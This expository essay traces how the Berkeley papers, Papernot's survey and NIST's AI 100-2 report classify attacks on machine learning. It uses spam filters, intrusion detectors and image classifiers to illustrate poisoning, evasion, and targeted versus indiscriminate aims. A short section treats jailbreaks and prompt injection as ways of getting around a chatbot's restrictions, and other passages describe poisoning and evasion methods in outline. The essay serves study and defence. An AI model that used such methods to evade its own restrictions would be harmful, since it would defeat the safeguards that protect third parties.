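# Integrity, availability and privacy attacks, targeted and indiscriminate, in early classifications of attacks on machine learning

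## The filters, their errors and the classification of attacks on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine learning in the presence of an opponent who wants it to fail. The field grew up around security tools that learn from examples, such as programs that separate spam from legitimate email or intrusions from normal network traffic. These programs improve with more data, but some of that data comes from the people they are meant to stop. Between 2006 and 2011, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues elsewhere, classified the attacks this makes possible by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm the attack does and how narrowly it is targeted.

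*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed the classification at a computer security conference in Taipei, with an intrusion detector as the running example. Four of its five authors extended the classification in a journal article, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which described the attacks as a game between attacker and defender, sorted the published literature into the classes and tried attacks on a working spam filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) restated the scheme and added privacy to the harms it covers.

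In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010), one of the group, traces the work to an earlier project in which he and others at Berkeley built a learning system to detect email viruses. Because virus writers adapt, he came to doubt how long the detector would remain effective, and then to suspect that the learning component could itself become a weak point.

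### Two filters that retrain

SpamBayes, the spam filter in the 2010 and 2011 papers, breaks each message into tokens (mostly words). It gives every token a score between 0 and 1, based on how often the token has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, or "ham". A score near 1 indicates spam. To classify a new message, the filter treats the token scores as independent evidence, combines them into a single score with a standard statistical test, and compares that score with two thresholds to label the message ham, spam or "unsure".

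Because spam changes, a filter of this kind periodically retrains on new mail, often using every available message. An attacker therefore doesn't need to break into a system to add to the training data, and may only need to send the user an email.

A network intrusion detector does a similar job on traffic. In the example that Barreno and colleagues used in 2006, the detector trains on normal events and intrusions, then labels each network event it receives "normal" or "intrusion". Older detectors used rules hand-written by experts and often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to learning. Barreno and colleagues use "intrusion" for an action aimed at a computer system and "attack" for one aimed at the learner that guards it.

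Other detectors need no labelled intrusions. Huang and colleagues describe one for Abilene, a backbone network in the United States. It records the volume of traffic on the network's links as 54 numbers for each slice of time. It then models normal traffic using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. The detector flags traffic that fits the model poorly as an anomaly, such as a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service to knock it out. Every week it retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding whatever it flagged, but any anomaly it missed becomes part of the next week's model of normal traffic.

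For a filter with labelled examples, Barreno and colleagues write training as a minimisation. From a class of candidate rules the learner picks

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

where $x$ is an input such as an email, $y$ is its true label, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $\rho$ penalises complicated rules and $\lambda$ sets how much that second penalty weighs. A rule that does well on old mail will do well on new mail only if the new mail resembles the old. Statisticians call this the stationarity assumption, and an attacker can break it from either end, by slipping examples of their own into the sum or by sending the finished filter messages unlike anything in it.

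### Two kinds of error

All of this work treats filtering as binary classification, in which every input is either harmful or harmless and the filter labels it as one or the other. The harmful class is called "positive", as in a medical test, where a positive result is usually bad news. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Filter labels it harmful and blocks it | Filter labels it harmless and lets it through |
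|---|---|---|
| **Harmful input** | Correct (true positive) | False negative: spam in the inbox, an intrusion on the network |
| **Harmless input** | False positive: a real email in the spam folder, a customer cut off | Correct (true negative) |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that get through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks. A designer can usually reduce errors of one kind by accepting more of the other, and Nelson says the right balance depends on the application. He notes that designers of anomaly detectors commonly tune the detector to a chosen false positive rate on data held back from training, then measure the resulting false negative rate.

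SpamBayes's "unsure" label does not fit this table. Barreno and colleagues report the filter's results with no attacker present, after training on inboxes of about 1,000 messages. It labelled 97% of ham correctly and 2.5% unsure, and sent practically none to spam. It caught 80% of spam, labelled 18% unsure and passed 2.6% as ham. Barreno and colleagues count errors by what the user sees. Users see unsure messages along with ham, so the false positive rate is close to zero and the false negative rate is about a fifth. If an unsure verdict on a legitimate message also counts as an error, the false positive rate is 2.5%. This gap is small, but it can be large under attack, and they plot their attack results both ways.

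### The security triad

Computer security has an older classification of harms, the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or a system without authorization. Availability means that authorized people can use a system when they need it.

Two of these words reappear in the Berkeley classification, but the Berkeley researchers did not present it as the triad applied to machine learning. Barreno and colleagues neither named the triad nor cited a source for it in 2006 or in their 2010 article. Huang and colleagues list integrity, availability and privacy together without mentioning it. Nelson's section on what he took from computer security does not include the triad either. It lists studying attacks before deployment, relying on as few secrets as possible, not underestimating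 the adversary, and writing down a formal threat model.

The 2010 article instead argues from the purpose of a security classifier, which is to catch malicious events and keep them from interfering with the system. It divides that purpose into an integrity goal, to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and an availability goal, to keep them from disturbing normal operation. False negatives threaten the integrity goal, and false positives tend to threaten the availability goal.

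The explicit link to the triad came later, in *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. *SoK* uses what it calls the classical model of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and redefines each term. Attacks on confidentiality try to expose the model's structure or parameters, or the data used to build it, such as patient records. Attacks on integrity induce outputs or behaviour the attacker chooses. Attacks on availability aim to prevent access to meaningful outputs or to features of the system.

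The difference in origin matters for readers who come to the Berkeley papers from general computer security. In the ordinary sense, corrupting a filter's training data arguably damages its integrity, whatever the effect. In the Berkeley scheme, the label depends on the effect. The attack is an integrity attack if the corrupted filter lets spam through, and an availability attack if it blocks the user's real mail.

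### Three axes and eight classes

The Berkeley researchers classify attacks along three axes, which they call influence, security violation and specificity. Security violation separates integrity attacks from availability attacks, though the wording varies from paper to paper, and from 2011 it also includes privacy attacks. They treat specificity as a spectrum from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs.

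Influence concerns the attacker's access to training. A training-time attack, which the Berkeley researchers call causative, changes the data from which the system learns. A test-time attack, which they call exploratory, targets only the finished system, sometimes by sending it queries and observing the answers. Huang and colleagues express the distinction as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$. The attacker chooses a procedure $A^{(train)}$ for tampering with the training data and a procedure $A^{(eval)}$ for shaping the inputs that come after training. Training yields a rule $f = H(D^{(train)})$, and the players then compare its predictions on the later inputs with the true labels. A test-time attack has no $A^{(train)}$, so the attacker cannot change $f$. In a training-time attack, the attacker can influence $f$ and may also be able to shape the later inputs.

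The game represents security violation and specificity through its costs. In the 2010 version, every input carries a cost $C(x, f(x), y)$ to the defender, which depends on the input, the filter's label and the true label, and the attacker wants the total to be high. In an integrity attack, the high costs fall on harmful inputs that the filter labels harmless, and in an availability attack they fall on harmless inputs that it labels harmful. Few inputs carry a high cost if the attack is targeted, and many do if it is indiscriminate. Barreno and colleagues hold that the three axes vary independently, which gives at least eight classes with two values per axis. They illustrate all eight with attacks on a spam filter.

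| Influence | Specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time (causative) | Targeted | The spam foretold: mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam | The rogue filter: mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
| Training-time (causative) | Indiscriminate | The spam foretold: mis-train it to pass any one of several spams | The rogue filter: mis-train it to block normal email broadly |
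| Test-time (exploratory) | Targeted | The shifty spammer: disguise one chosen spam | The unwanted reply: flood one particular inbox |
| Test-time (exploratory) | Indiscriminate | The shifty spammer: disguise any spam that will get through | The unwanted reply: flood any of several inboxes |

In "the spam foretold", the attacker sends innocent-looking emails before a spam campaign, using the same words as the coming advertisement in a different order. A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so after training on the innocent emails it lets the advertisement through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it is hard to make the filter treat words with a long history in spam as innocent.

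In "The rogue filter", the attack works the other way round. The attacker sends emails that combine obvious spam with ordinary vocabulary, and retraining on them raises the spam scores of the ordinary words. The filter then begins to block the user's normal mail. The attacker might be a merchant who wants to block a competitor's orders, or a spammer who hopes the user will switch the filter off.

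The shifty spammer rewrites spam, for example by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms, and does not interfere with the filter's training. Spammers were already using this attack against deployed filters. The attack is limited because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

For the remaining two cells, the attacker sends out a large spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. Bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. The paper calls this "the unwanted reply" in its table and "the mistaken identity" in its text. The attack is an odd fit for the classification because the replies are not spam, so a filter that lets them through has made no error, and the harm to availability involves no false positive. The paper points out that it makes no sense to aim such an attack at a particular message, because it affects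 the whole inbox. "Targeted" therefore has to mean aimed at a person in this row, whereas in the other rows it means aimed at an email.

The existing literature filled the eight classes unevenly when Barreno and colleagues sorted it. They placed one theoretical result, published by Kearns and Li in 1993, in all four training-time classes. It concerns a learner that should err on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs and an attacker who fully controls a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples. If $\beta \geq \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the attacker can in general prevent the learner from succeeding. For a target error of 5%, that takes a little under 4.8% of the training data. The theorem counts all errors alike, whatever their kind and whoever's mail they affect, so it applies equally to integrity and availability attacks, both targeted and indiscriminate. The classes describe an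 attacker's access and purpose, and one method can serve several purposes.

The test-time availability cells were nearly empty by comparison. In their 2006 grid, Barreno and colleagues offered little more for them than "find a set of points misclassified by the learner". By 2010 their one published example was a study of ordinary denial of service on the internet that did not involve learning. They suspected that an attacker who wants to shut down a system, but has no control over its training, has easier ways to do it.

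## Integrity and availability as kinds of error

The security violation axis sorts attacks by the harm they do, but the Berkeley papers define each harm largely by the errors a filter makes. In all three papers, integrity attacks cause false negatives. The definition of availability changed between 2006 and 2010 and partly reverted in 2011, so the class of some attacks depends on which paper's definition is used.

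### Three definitions of availability

An integrity attack needs only one false negative. Barreno and colleagues, in their 2006 grid, describe the targeted training-time attack as permitting a specific intrusion and the indiscriminate one as permitting at least one intrusion.

The 2006 definition of availability is much stricter, requiring an attack to cause so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". Barreno and colleagues call this a broader class of attack than an integrity attack. Because integrity depends on the type of error and availability on the number of errors, an attack that lets nearly every intrusion through could count as both.

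It is unclear whether an availability attack must cause both false positives and false negatives. On a strict reading of the definition, an attack that causes only false positives would not count, however many it causes. But the example given is a detector that rejects many legitimate web connections, perhaps until the administrator disables it, and those errors are all false positives. The definition was probably meant to include any mixture of errors, even false positives alone.

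Even the looser reading doesn't cover every attack. Suppose an attacker wants the filter to block a specific email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The error is a false positive, so this isn't an integrity attack. It isn't an availability attack either, because the filter makes only one error and remains usable. The nearest cell in the 2006 grid is for attacks that make the system unusable for one person or service, which requires much more than blocking one email.

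The 2010 definition closes this gap. Barreno and colleagues now say that availability attacks "cause denial of service, usually via false positives", and they set no minimum number of errors. The targeted version of the rogue filter therefore qualifies, even though it blocks only one message. But the definition no longer mentions false negatives. The 2006 definition could have covered an attack that trains a filter so badly that it passes all spam and is useless to its owner. In the 2010 scheme, the same attack looks like a large-scale integrity attack.

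Barreno and colleagues use the word "usually" inconsistently in the 2010 article. In the introduction, they describe availability attacks as aimed at false positives. They add "usually" in the formal definition, then omit it when they explain the definition a few lines later. The word matters because some denial-of-service attacks involve no classification error and would have no class without it. Examples are the bounce messages in "the unwanted reply" and a flood of messages that are slow to process.

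Huang and colleagues use both definitions of an availability attack in 2011. Their list of attack types uses the 2006 wording, which refers to many errors of both kinds, but omits the remark that availability is broader. The explanation below the list uses the 2010 wording, which describes a denial of service in which the filter wrongly blocks harmless inputs. They don't comment on the difference. One of their two attacks on SpamBayes gets the filter to block legitimate mail in bulk, which fits either definition. The other aims to get one specific legitimate email blocked. They call this an availability attack too, but it fits only the 2010 definition.

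### The cost of an error

The 2010 article also gives the distinction a mathematical form. At the end of the game between attacker and defender, the defender pays

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

where $E$ is the set of inputs that arrive after training and $C$ is the cost of giving input $x$ the label $f(x)$ when its true label is $y$. The cost can be negative, in which case it is a benefit.

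This cost differs from the penalty $\ell(y, f(x))$ that the filter minimises in training. The penalty depends only on the two labels, while $C$ also depends on the message, so $C$ can be higher for a lost job offer than for a lost newsletter. Barreno and colleagues explain that learners minimise a penalty of this kind because people usually cannot express the true cost precisely and efficiently. An attack that barely affects the penalty may therefore still have a high true cost.

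If correct labels cost nothing and all errors of one kind cost the same, the sum reduces to

$$c_{FN} N_{FN} + c_{FP} N_{FP}$$

where $N_{FN}$ and $N_{FP}$ count the two kinds of error and $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ are their prices. An integrity attack goes with a high $c_{FN}$ and an availability attack with a high $c_{FP}$.

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The integrity scale gives each missed spam message a weight of 10 and each blocked real email a weight of 1. The availability scale reverses these weights.

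| | Missed spam (false negatives) | Blocked real mail (false positives) | All errors | Cost, integrity scale | Cost, availability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 | 5 | 55 | 505 | 100 |
| After an integrity attack | 300 | 5 | 305 | 3,005 | 350 |
| After an availability attack | 20 | 200 | 220 | 400 | 2,020 |
| Filter reduced to tossing a coin | 250 | 250 | 500 | 2,750 | 2,750 |

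The availability attack here raises the spam scores of ordinary words, so the filter blocks more legitimate mail and more spam. Because it misses less spam, its cost on the integrity scale falls from 505 to 400. A defender who counted only missed spam would conclude that the filter had improved.

Counting all errors together is also misleading. The integrity attack causes more errors than the availability attack, 305 against 220, but a user who loses 40% of their real mail will probably give up on the filter sooner than one who has to delete a lot of spam. The coin-tossing filter is the clearest case of availability loss by the 2006 definition, since it makes many errors of both kinds. In the 2010 scheme, it does badly on both scales and belongs to neither class in particular.

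Suppose the user responds to the availability attack by switching off the filter. All 500 spam messages then arrive along with the real mail, and the total on the integrity scale is 5,000. A spammer may have wanted this from the start. Barreno and colleagues classify an attack by the errors that benefit the attacker, so by their test the spammer's attack is an integrity attack. Huang and colleagues give the same motive for their bulk attack but classify it as an availability attack. In practice they go by the errors the attack causes directly.

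For ease of exposition, Barreno and colleagues assume that every cost to the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit. Taken literally, this makes the user's costs depend on the attacker's motives, so a missed spam would cost the user 10 when a spammer is attacking and 1 when a dishonest merchant is. They add that their arguments don't need the assumption and extend to any cost functions. If attacker and defender each have their own function, the user's costs no longer depend on the attacker's motives. The attacker's function then determines the class of the attack, and the defender's determines the damage.

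### What the word "integrity" protects

The assets in the 2010 integrity goal are whatever the filter protects, such as a mailbox or a computer on the network. "Integrity" here means that attackers don't get past the filter, whether or not the filter or the data it learned from is intact.

This usage differs from the ordinary one, in which an integrity attack is one that tampers with the system. The rogue filter has been tampered with, yet the attack on it counts as an availability attack. The shifty spammer's attack counts as an integrity attack even though it leaves the filter unchanged. The Berkeley scheme records tampering on a separate axis, influence.

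Two attacks on Polygraph show that an attack's label depends entirely on its effect. Polygraph was a research system that learned to recognise malicious programs that change their form as they spread. It included two learners. One produced signatures that required several features to be present together, and the other weighed features as separate evidence, much as SpamBayes does. Newsome and others published the attacks in 2006, and Barreno and colleagues describe both as adding spurious features to the malicious examples in the training data.

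The first learner produces a signature that requires the spurious features, so the attacker can get a malicious program through by leaving them out. This is an integrity attack. In an availability attack on the second learner, the spurious features become evidence of malice, and the detector blocks harmless traffic that contains them. The tampering is much the same in both cases, and the data are equally corrupt.

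The Berkeley labels are useful to the owner of a mailbox, who mainly wants to know what will arrive and what will go missing. The drawback is that "integrity" is also still used in its ordinary sense. For example, the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends "integrity attestation" for training sets, meaning a check that nobody has altered them. The check is meant to protect against poisoning that damages availability, so a reader has to keep both meanings in mind within one page.

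### More than two classes

"False negative" and "false positive" make sense only if one class of inputs is harmful and the other harmless. Barreno and colleagues therefore confine their analysis to two classes, noting that extending it to more "is not straightforward" and leaving that to future work. They argue that most working systems make a single basic distinction, for example between messages the user will see and messages the user will never see. They use this same distinction to reduce the three labels of SpamBayes to two.

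The cost formula isn't limited to two classes, since $C$ can take ten labels as easily as two, but the names "integrity" and "availability" are harder to extend. With $k$ classes, there are $k(k-1)$ ways to mistake one class for another. A spam filter has two, a system with three classes has six, and a program that reads handwritten digits has 90. Mistaking a 7 for a 1 can't be classed as admitting something harmful or blocking something harmless unless we know what the digits are for.

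More classes also separate two aims that coincide in a spam filter. If a two-class filter gives spam the wrong label, the label can only be "ham". The digit reader has nine wrong answers for every image, so an attacker may be content with any of them or may insist on one. In the 2018 version of their survey, Papernot and colleagues call the first aim simple misclassification and the second source-target misclassification. For the second, the attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ to an input $x$ such that

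$$h(x + r) = l$$

where $h$ is the model and $l$ is the label the attacker wants. For simple misclassification, any $l$ other than the model's original answer will do.

The difference affects how well an attack works. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wore spectacle frames printed with a pattern designed to mislead a face recognition model. The frames could make the model mistake the wearer for someone else, but they had more limited success in making it name a particular person chosen by the attacker. The Berkeley categories do not make this distinction.

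Results of training-time attacks on two-class problems may not carry over to problems with more classes either. Papernot and colleagues discuss a two-class experiment in which randomly flipping about 40% of the training labels was enough to degrade a classifier. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could get a comparable effect with about 30%. With only two classes, swapping a label is sure to do a lot of damage, and Papernot and colleagues think it unclear whether the attack would work with more.

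We can sometimes recover the two old kinds of error, false negatives and false positives, from how a system uses its labels. If a car that reads traffic signs takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, it drives on into danger, which resembles a false negative. If it takes a speed limit sign for a stop sign, it halts for no reason, which resembles a false positive. Papernot and colleagues treat a car that an attacker forces to halt as a case of denial of service. In 2016 their reason is that the car stops traffic on the highway, and in the 2018 version it is that the owner can't use the car. The model and its mistake are the same in both versions, but the versions differ in whose access counts. This fits their broader view that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and only makes sense for the whole system.

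Free text is harder still, because the cost $C(x, f(x), y)$ needs a true label $y$, and a request for a summary has no single correct answer. A person could grade each answer and treat the grade as a cost, but we couldn't tell from a low grade whether the fault was more like a false negative or a false positive. Some decisions in a text system do have two outcomes, such as whether to answer a request or refuse it, and false negatives and false positives still apply there. For everything else, a classification of attacks needs a definition of integrity that doesn't depend on harmful and harmless classes.

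### Integrity as the attacker's choice of output

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues defined integrity attacks by whether the attacker chooses the output. This definition works for digits, traffic signs and text, but it also reclassifies some older cases. A merchant who gets a mail filter to block a rival's orders has chosen the filter's output, so the attack meets their definition of an integrity attack. It also meets their definition of an availability attack, because it denies someone access to their mail. Papernot and colleagues accept that the two kinds of attack have similar goals and methods.

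In one example, they count false positives in a face recognition system as damage to integrity. The Berkeley researchers would classify these errors the same way, because the system accepts a harmful input, but they use "positive" differently. In face recognition a positive is normally a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in. For the Berkeley researchers a positive is an intruder, so an impostor who gets in is a false negative.

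Papernot and colleagues do disagree with Barreno and colleagues about how to classify poisoning. They hold that changing the training data attacks the integrity of the learning system, so they discuss poisoning under integrity whatever errors it causes. This use of the word is close to its ordinary meaning, since the attacker has altered the model. They also put the theorem by Kearns and Li under integrity, although Barreno and colleagues had entered it in all four training-time classes.

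Papernot and colleagues also define availability more broadly than the blocking of inputs. They include attacks that lower the quality of a model's outputs, slow the model down or cut off access to it. They count the model's confidence in its answer as part of quality, but they also discuss confidence under integrity. Their example is an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only when its confidence passes a threshold, so an attacker can prevent the alarm by lowering that confidence. In the Berkeley scheme, this is a false negative.

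### The NIST definitions

NIST intends its report to give the field a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition appears to be current. NIST's page lists no newer edition, only a corrected file from April 2025 and an error, noted that June, to be fixed in a later revision.

Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. For predictive systems, they define an availability attack as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. An integrity attack makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. The attacker's third possible goal is to compromise privacy. They define none of these attacks in terms of false negatives or false positives. In a 2025 talk, Vassilev shortened the definition of integrity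 violations to causing incorrect model output. On its own, that phrase covers every error in the table of 1,000 messages, including the blocked mail.

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by a different criterion, the range of inputs it affects. Poisoning that damages availability typically degrades the model on all inputs, while poisoning that damages integrity affects a small set of them. They therefore classify an attack on detectors that guard industrial control systems as an availability attack. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is retraining, and the detector later produces false negatives by missing real attacks. Huang and colleagues had described a very similar attack, which poisons a detector of abnormal network traffic so that it misses a later flood, as having an integrity goal.

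The definitions classify the two middle cases of a poisoned spam filter below differently. They classify the first and last cases the same way if errors of one kind are enough to make a filter unusable in the 2006 sense.

| Effect of the poisoning | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one chosen spam | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
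| Passes nearly all spam | Integrity, and availability if the filter becomes unusable | Integrity | Availability |
| Blocks one chosen real email | Neither | Availability | Integrity |
| Blocks most real mail | Availability, unless the definition requires both kinds of error | Availability | Availability |

Drawing the line where NIST does has a practical advantage. Vassilev and colleagues point out that broad poisoning usually shows up in the standard measures of performance, while narrow poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. In the invented example, the filter labels 94.5% of messages correctly before any attack, 69.5% after the integrity attack and 78% after the availability attack. A routine test would catch either attack. If the attacker had arranged for just one extra message to pass, the figure would have dropped only to 94.4%. Defenders therefore need to look for broad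 and narrow attacks in different ways. The drawback of NIST's approach is that it no longer treats goal and breadth as separate axes for poisoning.

### Misuse as an added goal

For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as attacker goals and add a fourth, misuse enablement. Here the attacker tries to get around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use, such as those that keep it from producing harmful material. These restrictions may be standing instructions from the developer or training that teaches the model to refuse. Cisco, which employs two of the report's authors, notes that the edition before the 2025 one had already added misuse for generative systems.

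Misuse is in some ways the modern attack most like the original integrity attack. The shifty spammer rewords an advertisement so that a filter trained to stop it lets it through. A jailbreak works in much the same way: the attacker words a forbidden request so that a chatbot answers it. The answer suits the attacker and goes against what the developer intended, so a jailbreak would seem to meet the NIST definition of integrity as well.

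One reason to distinguish evading a spam filter from jailbreaking a chatbot is that the two defenses protect different people. A spam filter protects its user from outsiders, while a chatbot's restrictions constrain the user, often to protect third parties outside the conversation. A successful jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, but it is a failure for the system's owner and perhaps for the public.

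Vassilev and colleagues don't divide misuse further by the kind of harm, because the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same whatever the attacker wants to do afterwards. One technique can also serve several of the four goals. Their index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that overrides the developer's instructions, under all four.

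## Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

The specificity axis is a continuous spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an attacker at the indiscriminate end has a "more flexible goal", such as "any false negative". Huang and colleagues kept this wording in 2011 and added that they sort attacks into two groups only for simplicity.

The example fits some indiscriminate attacks better than others. "Any false negative" describes an attacker who needs only a single error. An attacker who wants to block most of a user's mail also aims at a broad class of inputs, but needs many errors to succeed.

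### Any one input, or many

In the indiscriminate rows of the 2006 grid, the training-time integrity attacker needs the learner to permit only one intrusion, while the availability attacker needs it to make enough errors to become unusable. The spam examples that Barreno and colleagues gave in 2010 show the same difference. The spammer needs any one variant of a message to get through, while the other attacker tries to block a significant portion of all legitimate mail.

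Let $S$ be the set of inputs the attacker cares about and $f$ the filter. For the integrity attacker, $S$ contains harmful inputs, and the attack succeeds if

$$\exists\, x \in S : f(x) = \text{harmless}$$

For the availability attacker, $S$ contains harmless inputs, and the attack succeeds if

$$\frac{|\{x \in S : f(x) = \text{harmful}\}|}{|S|} \geq \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the share of blocked inputs at which the system becomes useless to its owner. If $S$ has only one member, both conditions require the filter to get that one input wrong. They come apart as $S$ grows. Each extra variant gives the integrity attacker another chance, but each extra legitimate message adds to the number that the availability attacker has to block.

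Suppose a spammer has 50 versions of an advertisement, each with an independent 2% chance of passing the filter. A spammer who insists on one particular version succeeds 2% of the time, while one who will accept any version succeeds with probability $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The true figure would be lower because real variants resemble each other, so a filter tends to catch or miss them together. Another attacker wants a user to give up on the filter, and thinks this will happen once the user loses 200 of 500 real messages, or 40%. If the filter wrongly blocks each real message with a probability of 2%, the user loses only about 10.

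I think the difference comes down to who writes the inputs.

A spammer who finds one message that gets past the filter can send it repeatedly, producing as many false negatives as they like. To cause false positives, an attacker has to make the filter misclassify legitimate mail that other people write. Huang and colleagues point out that the attacker in their SpamBayes experiments cannot control the legitimate messages that arrive after training.

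The cost function of the 2010 article does not separate the two aims, since it spreads high costs over many inputs in either case.

Indiscriminate availability attacks can aim at any one target, as well as at many, and integrity attacks can seek many false negatives rather than any one. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) describes an attacker who sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, so that the detector blocks that machine. In the indiscriminate version, the attacker may pick "any convenient machine" or may switch between many machines to cause more disruption. Barreno also allows for integrity attackers with a long-term goal, who want to keep finding false negatives rather than find one.

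Even a targeted attacker may succeed with any one of several inputs. In the 2006 grid, the targeted test-time integrity attacker looks for a permitted intrusion "from a small set of possibilities", while the indiscriminate one looks for any permitted intrusion. The condition for success is the same in both cells, and only the size of $S$ differs. The idea of a continuous spectrum works best in this part of the grid.

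The breadth of the aim also affects which defenses might help. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to the filter's line between harmful and harmless inputs. A targeted attacker has to push that line past one particular input, which is harder without knowing exactly where the line is. They listed this defense only against targeted attacks. If a spammer has 50 versions to choose from, moving the line might block one version but let another through. Randomness also raises the filter's ordinary error rate. Barreno and colleagues left the right amount as an open problem and called their proposed defenses speculative.

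### What the attacker aims at

The definitions describe a target as one or more inputs, but the examples don't follow this definition. The table lists the target of the targeted attack in each class.

| | 2006 grid | Barreno's 2008 thesis | 2010 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time integrity | A specific intrusion | A particular virus | A particular spam |
| Training-time availability | One person or service | A protocol or destination | A particular legitimate message |
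| Test-time integrity | A small set of possible intrusions | A chosen intrusion | A chosen spam |
| Test-time availability | A set of misclassified inputs | One machine | One inbox |

The integrity attacks all aim at harmful inputs. The availability attacks aim at people, services, protocols, machines, messages or inboxes, depending on the paper. The last entry in the 2006 column barely specifies a target, and the grid has no separate description of the indiscriminate version of that attack. Barreno added one in his thesis, where the indiscriminate attacker interferes with traffic generally.

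An attack on one person can be targeted in one sense and indiscriminate in another. In a company with 100 employees who each receive 50 real emails a day, one attacker might block all of a single employee's mail, and another might block 1% of everyone's. Each attack causes 50 false positives a day out of 5,000 messages. The first is targeted at the level of people but indiscriminate at the level of that employee's messages, because it blocks them regardless of content. This attack fits the 2006 description of a system made unusable for one person. Under the second attack, each employee loses an average of one message every two days and may not notice.

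A service can be a target in the same way. Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, a system that watches a network for infected machines and writes rules to block the worms they spread. As Barreno and colleagues describe the attack, a machine under the attacker's control scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. The machine then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests for a chosen resource, and Autograph learns a rule that also blocks legitimate requests for it. The attacker chooses a single resource, but the attack denies access to everyone who uses it. Barreno and colleagues list this work in both the targeted and the indiscriminate cells of their survey.

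The same difficulty arises with organisations. In the 2010 article, flooding inboxes across an organisation, rather than one person's inbox, is an indiscriminate attack, though the organisation's security staff would presumably call it targeted.

### Which wrong answer the attacker wants

In research on classifiers with many classes, "targeted" can also mean that the attacker wants the classifier to output a particular wrong label, which Papernot and colleagues call source-target misclassification. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that an earlier paper on test-time attacks had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" this way, and that readers could confuse this with the older usage.

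They proposed two separate terms. Attack specificity keeps the older meaning and describes which inputs, users or services the attacker targets. Error specificity describes whether the attacker wants a particular wrong output. Source-target misclassification is error-specific, and simple misclassification, where any wrong label is enough, is error-generic. Biggio and Roli, who had both worked on the 2017 paper, used the same terms in *Wild Patterns* (2018), a survey of the field's first decade.

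The two choices are independent, as an example from Biggio and Roli's survey shows. The vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, classifies objects into 28 kinds, including cups, detergents and hair sprayers. An attacker could have any of four aims.

| | Error-generic | Error-specific |
|---|---|---|
| **One bottle of detergent** | The robot takes the bottle for anything but detergent | The robot takes the bottle for a cup |
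| **All objects** | The robot gets most objects wrong | The robot takes most objects for cups |

For a test-time attack, Biggio and Roli write each aim as a quantity to maximise. The model gives an image $x'$ a score $f_i(x')$ for each class $i$ and chooses the class with the highest score. If $k$ is the true class, the error-generic attacker maximises

$$\max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. The error-specific attacker has chosen a class $t$ and maximises its lead over all the others:

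$$f_t(x') - \max_{l \neq t} f_l(x')$$

In both cases, the altered image $x'$ must stay within a set distance of the original, so that the change remains small.

Suppose the model scores a picture of the bottle at 0.60 for detergent, 0.30 for hair sprayer and 0.10 for cup. After a small change to the picture, the scores are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The error-generic attack has succeeded, because hair sprayer now leads detergent by 0.05. An error-specific attacker who wanted "cup" has not yet succeeded, because cup trails hair sprayer by 0.30. Error-specific attacks usually need a larger change to the image, because an error-generic attacker can choose whichever wrong class is nearest.

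Biggio and colleagues altered a picture of detergent to make the robot's vision system label it a cup. They measured each change as the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. The system still recognised the detergent at a distance of 100, but labelled it a cup at 250. Biggio and Roli say a viewer can barely see the changes even above 150 to 200.

Training-time attacks can also be error-specific. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses the labels the poisoned model should give to a set of test examples, then searches for poisoning data that makes the model produce those labels. To make a digit classifier label every 7 as a 1, the attacker would relabel the 7s in this set as 1s and keep the true labels on the other digits. The attacker can use the same labels to confine the damage to a chosen group of inputs or users, by keeping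 the true labels on all other examples.

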